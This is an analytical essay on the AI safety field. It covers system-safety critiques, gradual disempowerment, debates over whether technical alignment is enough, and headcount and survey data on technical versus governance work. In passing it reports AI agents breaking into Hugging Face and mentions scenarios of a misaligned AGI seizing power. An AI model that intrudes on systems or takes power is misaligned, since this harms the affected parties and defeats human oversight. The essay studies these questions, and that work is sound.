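| Safe parts don't guarantee a safe system | Operators at Chernobyl said they had followed procedure | Companies certify a model and neglect the system around it |
| Organisations pass responsibility down | Investigators blamed the pilots of Air France flight 447 | A "human in the loop" takes the blame |

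In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle. The software failed to recognise the victim, and the safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, didn't prevent the crash. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. An engineer who looked only for broken parts would find faulty software and an inattentive driver, and would recommend better software and a more attentive driver.

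A system safety analysis examines why the safety of people on the road depended on those two controls. The loss was a death, and the hazard was a car approaching someone it hadn't recognised while nobody was actively driving. The human control was weak by design, because people who supervise a machine without operating it become complacent and lose track of what is happening. Researchers had known this since at least the 1980s, so whoever decided to rely on a passive driver shared responsibility for the crash. Kroll and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for the driver's position, because the driver absorbed the blame as the front of a car absorbs an impact.

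The remedy would also have to change how the operator and machine work together. Kroll and colleagues quote a design principle from 1915, when factory owners routinely blamed workers for injuries. Under this principle, if safety depends on an action by the operator, the machine should be unable to continue until the operator performs it. A test car built this way might slow down whenever its driver looked away.

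An AI system can also do harm when its software works well. Kroll and colleagues cite a model that helped decide which American patients would get extra care. Its developers measured how ill patients were by the cost of their past treatment. Much less is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated how ill Black patients were, and predicting costs more accurately would not have helped. The developers had worried about bias but didn't see that their choice of measure would cause it.

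Kroll and colleagues suggest measures such as giving safety staff senior positions and appointing people to look for the worst that could happen. They warn that an official critic is of little use without independence, information and protection from retaliation. They argue that the most important factor is whether the organisation has agreed in advance to treat certain concerns as decisive, so that nobody has to win the same argument each time. Anthropic's promise to pause was such an agreement, but the company later dropped it.

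Kroll and colleagues were not the first to bring system safety to AI. They cite Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, who argued in 2023 that AI safety is as much a social and organisational matter as safety in older industries is. Dobbe has since warned that many technical methods confuse safety with better performance and leave responsibility to front-line developers or the people who use the finished tools. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who is part of the AI safety community, has also drawn on safety engineering, but Kroll and colleagues list him with Bostrom and Yudkowsky among writers who treat AI as so new that old safety methods won't work.

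Raji, Dobbe, and Kroll and colleagues are critics from outside the safety community, although one of them, Andrew Smart, works at Google Research. Kroll and colleagues reject the whole subject of existential risk from future AI because they think it draws attention away from real systems. Their method doesn't require this, because extinction can go on a list of losses like any other death, and the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to a real company whose controls failed. Their insistence that safety needs continual effort and can never be "solved" would also be useful to someone who worries about extinction.

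Krueger, Critch, Kulveit and Grietzer, by contrast, belong to the safety community in the broad sense, and Krueger and Critch have also done technical research. The two groups have more in common than their disagreement suggests. Smart and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh have written together about the causes of accidents. Kasirzadeh argues that many smaller harms from AI could accumulate into an existential catastrophe, and Kulveit and colleagues cite her as a forerunner.

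### How central this work is

Gradual disempowerment has become a recognised topic. The International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the largest in the field, included a version of the paper in its 2025 programme as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the paper, works at ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises the paper's reasoning, places gradual disempowerment in a new class of scenarios for how AI could cause a catastrophe.

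Kulveit still thinks the field leaves little room for this kind of research. He writes that careers, funding and professional networks in AI safety developed around other ways of thinking about risk, and that it is hard to persuade funders to support a project spanning several disciplines. He guesses that fewer than ten economists take the problem seriously. He also thinks it is against a frontier lab's interests for its staff to look closely at the problem, because the labs made their plans with technical dangers in mind and may have little influence over this one. His example is Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which describes future progress in biology in detail but says only that society will need to discuss what to do once the present economy stops making sense.

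He calls these impressions subjective, and he wants more people to work on his topic. But the labs' own documents partly support him. The thresholds in Google DeepMind's safety framework and Anthropic's policy mostly concern what a model can do. Neither company has said it would hold back a model because people were losing their influence over the economy or the state. OpenAI's leaders came closer in November 2026, when they proposed limits even for perfectly aligned AI.

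The work of Krueger, Critch and Kulveit shows that some people in AI safety think alignment isn't enough. It can't show what a typical researcher thinks, and Critch wrote partly because he believed many of his colleagues disagreed with him. People may also accept the argument without changing what they do. One technical researcher who replied to Kulveit's essay couldn't refute the idea that humanity might lose control even after solving alignment, but had many ideas about technical alignment and none about gradual disempowerment. The researcher admitted to an impulse to dismiss the second problem to justify continuing with the first, then decided to stay with technical work, which seemed to be going well, and suggested that other people look into gradual disempowerment.

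## What safety researchers believe and where people and money go

If a technical researcher accepts that alignment isn't enough but keeps working on it, that is evidence against the strong version of the charge and for the allocation version. It would help to know how common such researchers are. The researchers Stephen Casper and Steven Byrnes argued about this in 2025, but neither had many figures.

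### Casper, Byrnes and the circular definition

Casper, who does technical research himself, wrote in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* that agendas in the AI safety community commonly revolve around technical alignment. He wanted readers to consider whether a catastrophe is more likely to be caused by people following the best safety practices of their time or by people who ignore those practices or mean to do harm. If it is the latter, better practices won't prevent it on their own.

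Byrnes, who had also defended MIRI against Wei Dai, replied to Casper that technical researchers don't generally believe solving alignment is sufficient. Byrnes works on alignment and often discusses the other obstacles in public, and he said practically every alignment researcher he could think of also talked about governance and competition. He asked Casper to name someone who didn't, but could suggest only Dario Amodei himself, and joked that he would gladly expel Amodei from the community.

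Casper answered that he was judging people by what they did. He wrote that large parts of the community acted as if alignment were the answer, including most people who work on interpretability, deception by AI systems, or aligning systems too capable for people to supervise.

Byrnes thought this made the charge circular, since it is bound to be true of a community defined as people who do technical alignment research. He used "the AI safety community" for a wider group that includes Yudkowsky, Christiano, the staff of the main funders and the government institutes, and he said most of them reject the belief Casper was attacking. In practice, MIRI had moved from technical alignment to governance, and METR had grown out of Christiano's center. Byrnes guessed that Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) spent about as much on governance and outreach as on technical work, and that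 80,000 Hours steered about as many people into each. He admitted he didn't know either ratio.

His objection is a good one. *What Is AI Safety?* discusses a definition that would avoid the circularity, under which a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Treaty lawyers and interpretability researchers both qualify, so we can measure what share of the field is technical. Casper could also have avoided the circularity by limiting his criticism to the frontier companies and their allies. He told Byrnes that he was mainly addressing them, and he considered their focus on alignment out of proportion to its usefulness. That complaint isn't circular, because a company can choose how to divide its safety budget.

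Another technical researcher in the discussion agreed with Casper's general view. This person does technical work because they are relatively better at it, and gives almost all their donations to AI governance. They had the impression, without much confidence, that most technical safety people around Berkeley and San Francisco were in a similar position. If so, the fact that these people do technical work is weak evidence that they see AI risk as a purely technical problem.

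Casper and Byrnes also disagreed about how much more alignment research the world needs. Casper thinks it more likely than not that researchers are already good enough at alignment, and that further progress could speed up AI and make misuse worse. Byrnes expects future systems to be much harder to align. He thinks humanity must either never build superintelligence or find adequate safety methods and make sure everyone uses them. He compared this to research on dangerous viruses. Some laboratories take inadequate precautions, but he thinks inventing better ones is still worthwhile, as long as some people press laboratories to use them and others argue against doing the virus research at all. This comparison supports having some people in each job, but it doesn't establish how many.

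### Counting the people

The best available count is by Stephen McAleese, who estimated that in 2022 the equivalent of 300 full-time staff worked on technical AI safety and 100 on everything else, such as policy, governance and advocacy. His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives figures of about 600 and 500 for 2025. On these estimates, the technical share fell from 75% to 55% in three years.

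McAleese listed organisations and estimated the size of each from its staff page, LinkedIn and published work. He calls each estimate an intuitive guess. Part of the growth since 2022 probably comes from his list being longer. But he found that the number of researchers who give AI governance as their field on Google Scholar had risen from 45 to over 300, which suggests that much of the growth was real.

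He counted 90 technical safety researchers at AI companies: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. His list of non-technical staff included 10 at OpenAI and 10 at Google DeepMind. Excluding all these people lowers the technical share to 52%, a smaller change than one might expect.

However, the company figures are probably too low. One reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at over 40, and another was surprised that the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were so small. McAleese said he had looked for teams working full-time on safety, so he could be missing many employees who spend only some of their time on it.

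There are doubts about the non-technical column too. It includes 50 people at the European AI Office, which enforces the AI Act, and 15 each at the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which mostly study harms that AI already causes. It also includes 25 at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, though someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter were relevant to advanced AI. McAleese counted 100 evaluators at AISI, METR and Apollo Research as technical, although their work is largely meant to inform governments and the public.

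The technical share depends on how one settles these questions:

| Who counts | Technical | Other | Technical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's 2022 estimate | 300 | 100 | 75% |
| McAleese's 2025 estimate | 604 | 500 | 55% |
| 2025, without AI companies | 514 | 480 | 52% |
| 2025, if the companies had five times as many technical safety staff | 964 | 500 | 66% |
| 2025, without the AI Office, Ada Lovelace, AI Now and three-quarters of Leverhulme | 604 | 401 | 60% |
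| 2025, with the evaluators moved to the other column | 504 | 600 | 46% |

The factor of five is hypothetical, chosen to show how much depends on a number that outsiders can't check. By McAleese's figures, the allocation version was clearly true of people in the community in 2022, but by 2025 it was true only by a small margin, and only if testing models counts as technical. It would be clearly true in 2025 too if the companies employ several hundred safety researchers he couldn't find, which is plausible.

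The table can't show whether governance staff do a different kind of work from technical staff. An economist who studies mass unemployment and a policy analyst who writes rules for testing models go in the same column, though Pi would say the analyst is still working on a technical remedy.

### Money and career advice

Because of the bill for computing, money probably leans further towards technical work. If a technical researcher costs twice as much as anyone else in the field, McAleese's 604 technical staff take up 71% of the spending, although they make up only 55% of the people. (The factor of two is again only an illustration.)

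In their 2025 argument, neither Byrnes nor Casper knew how the field's largest funder divides its grants. Byrnes guessed that technical and governance work get about equal amounts and asked Casper for the real ratio, but Casper didn't supply one. If Byrnes was right, the governance money could hire more people than the technical money. Grant totals also leave out what the labs spend on their own safety teams, which can be hard to determine even from inside a lab. OpenAI's Superalignment team, for example, never learned how much of its promised computing power it was supposed to receive each year.

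Career advice matters because it affects how many people later go into technical work and how many into governance. If Byrnes is right that 80,000 Hours now sends people into both in roughly equal numbers, that would fit the growth in governance since 2022. Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors describe an older pattern in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the community's forums, and takes a job building language models at a technology company. They say this approximates a real path, which may help explain why the field filled up with engineers.

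### What the surveys asked

Nobody appears to have asked a large sample of safety researchers whether technical alignment would be enough to make advanced AI safe. That question would directly test the strong version of the claim. Existing surveys cover closely related questions.

Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, reported the answers of about 125 alignment researchers, equivalent to between a fifth and two-fifths of the technical staff that McAleese counted, depending on the year of the count. The respondents generally didn't think that current research was on track to solve alignment, or that it covered most of the plausible approaches.

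This doesn't show whether they thought solving alignment would be enough. Someone who thought it would be could be just as pessimistic about whether researchers will solve it in time, and that pessimism might even lead them to want only more technical research.

Berg and colleagues also asked, in a single question, about pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. A researcher who wanted regulators to take a few extra months over each model could agree, and so could one who wanted all frontier training to stop. Berg conceded that the wording couldn't separate these groups, and said the question was meant to find out whether researchers considered the current pace of progress acceptable.

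An earlier survey by Rob Bensinger of MIRI, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, came closer to addressing whether technical research is enough, though perhaps unintentionally. Bensinger asked respondents for the probability of two risks to humanity's future, one from doing too little technical safety research and the other from AI systems that don't do what their developers intend. In a note to the survey, he explained that someone might give a lower figure for the first if they thought misaligned AI would remain a serious danger even if civilisation made an enormous effort at technical research.

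For example, a person who answers 15% and 25% thinks that 10 percentage points of risk would remain however much technical research people did. The gap measures this shortfall only for misalignment, so a person could give the same figure twice and still expect an aligned AI to make a dictator unbeatable. The sample was also unusual, since Bensinger sent the survey directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI.

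Interviews give people more room to explain. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer talked to 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. They had to imagine that the safety community had prevented a catastrophe, and say what it had done. People could give several answers:

- Eight mentioned technical solutions. Five of them had thorough safety tests in mind, which companies could adopt voluntarily or governments could require.
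- Seven mentioned regulation, while two others said they were not enthusiastic about it.
- Six mentioned persuading other AI developers to take safety seriously.
- Four mentioned improving society's basic understanding of AI.
- Three mentioned slowing AI down, and one opposed this.

These are minimum figures, because not every subject came up in every interview. The 17 also weren't a representative sample, and the interviewer asks readers not to put much weight on the results. But people in the field evidently brought up regulation almost as readily as engineering, without a critic prompting them.

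One of the 17 came close to the strong version, suggesting that if roughly the first five AGI systems were sufficiently aligned, they might stop a misaligned sixth from taking power. Another respondent was sceptical of this idea, which, like MIRI's old plan, relies on safe AI to control dangerous AI. Ben Cottier fits the time-buying version better. He wanted to buy time because he wasn't optimistic about finding good ways to align AI soon and thought people would need to try many approaches. Nora Belrose fits none of the versions. She worried more about extreme inequality than about an AI takeover, and wanted more open-source AI so that a few companies wouldn't end up with all the power.

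The interviewer also asked which research direction or other activity would reduce the risk most, and here technical work had a clearer lead. Six people chose interpretability, and four chose tests of a model's outward behaviour. Another four wanted more governance research, or technical research that would help governments. Even people who expect politics to matter may think researchers can help most by doing technical work.

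A newer survey covers people with more influence over the field's priorities. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit of leaders in AI safety and related fields gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. An organiser said the survey came about partly because of disagreements over how the community was using its resources. Attendees had also written memos, and those calling for more emphasis on risks from *aligned* AI received many votes, which suggests that many voters did not think alignment was enough. But votes at one event are weak evidence, and people who attend such summits spend more time on strategy than a typical researcher does.

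Some people in AI safety think the technical problem is nearly solved. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks current methods will be enough to keep AI under human control. David Dalrymple, a programme director at ARIA, now estimates a 5–8% chance that AI causes human extinction even if nobody makes further progress on alignment, down from his earlier estimate of 40–50%.

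Dalrymple's change of mind suggests that he had attributed most of the extinction risk to a technical problem. But he gave odds only on extinction, not on whether the future would be fair or free, so he may still expect serious political trouble. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay calling for a far larger research effort, describes aligning superhuman systems as "an ML problem", meaning a machine learning problem. Like Bostrom's similar remark, this is a claim about alignment, not about AI risk as a whole.

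### "A narrow set of technical solutions"

The critics' best-known scholarly evidence about the community comes from Ahmed and her co-authors, whose earlier work Bristow and colleagues had relied on. In a 2024 study, Ahmed's group asked how the community develops and sustains itself. They examined online forums, career advice, AI forecasts, safety research, and prize competitions. They argued that people who meet through these activities come to share methods and moral convictions as well as an interest in AI. They also highlighted funding, particularly the grants that Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund made in 2022 before his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt.

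*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed et al., 2026) repeats the study's conclusion that the community's proposals have "converged around a narrow set of technical solutions". In the study, that sentence covers policy proposals as well as research, so it is close to Pi's complaint about policy groups that favour testing. SB 1047 only partly fits that complaint, since it also protected whistleblowers, and MIRI's draft treaty would ban the technology that the tests are supposed to make safe.

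Ahmed and her co-authors described a culture without counting its members. Their method is good for showing how an outlook spreads, but it can't establish what share of people hold it. They also left out lobbying, legislation and government service, where people in the community do most of their political work. Much of that work came later, with the fight over SB 1047 in the year they published and MIRI's treaty and SB 53 in 2025.

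Smart and colleagues collected 576 papers that cited four influential papers about training models to suit people's preferences. They kept the 94 that dealt seriously with "value alignment" and read them all themselves. Most of the 94 never define values. They use preferences as a substitute, typically by asking people which of two answers they like better, though some have an AI model choose instead.

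Byrnes's objection applies here too. Following citations from four papers on training methods will turn up mostly technical papers, so this sample can't show that safety researchers neglect politics. The finding that most of the papers leave "values" undefined is more useful, because it suggests that many alignment researchers settle a disputed goal without discussing it, as Selbst and colleagues warned.

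### Who works with whom

Safety researchers might still gain some of that expertise if they often worked with people who study AI's social effects. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller searched the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 to find out whether they do. They filtered 102,329 papers by keyword and used a language model to remove irrelevant ones, which left 6,442. About 45% used only safety keywords, 46% used only ethics keywords, and the rest used both.

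They then built a network linking co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper. In this network, 83% of the links joined people in the same category. Chains of five or fewer links connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random.

The divide is real, but some details make it look smaller. More than half of the authors in the network belonged to neither pure category. Two ethics authors were less likely to be connected within five steps (15%) than an ethics author and a safety author. Roytburg and Miller also warn that links between ethics and safety depend on a few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains between the fields. With the labels shuffled, the figure was still 53%, so most of this dependence arises because a few researchers write papers with a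 great many colleagues, as happens in other fields.

The keywords matter more than any of these numbers for judging how technical safety research is. Roytburg and Miller put "AI governance" and "AI regulation" on the ethics list, and they told the language model that AI safety is about technical challenges and that governance belongs to ethics. A paper on treaties by someone who fears extinction would therefore tend to count as ethics. That is a reasonable way to study how two research traditions interact, but the "safety" papers were bound to be mostly technical as a result.

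Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, avoided this problem by letting researchers choose their own category. They surveyed 93 people, recruited mostly through a conference for both fields. 32 described their main area as technical, 26 as sociotechnical, 25 as governance and 10 as normative, which covers work on moral principles. The technical researchers worked with other disciplines less often than the others did and placed less value on research with human subjects. In follow-up interviews, though, many technical researchers complained about colleagues who reduce complicated harms to a single score. Around 70% of the sample worked at universities, so the survey is weak evidence about the labs.

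Conference papers are a particularly poor record of this field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how people worried about existential risk from AI built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities. Roytburg and Miller left out journals, company reports and preprints, and political work rarely leads to a conference paper. A researcher who published two papers on interpretability and spent the rest of the year advising a legislature would appear in their data as purely technical.
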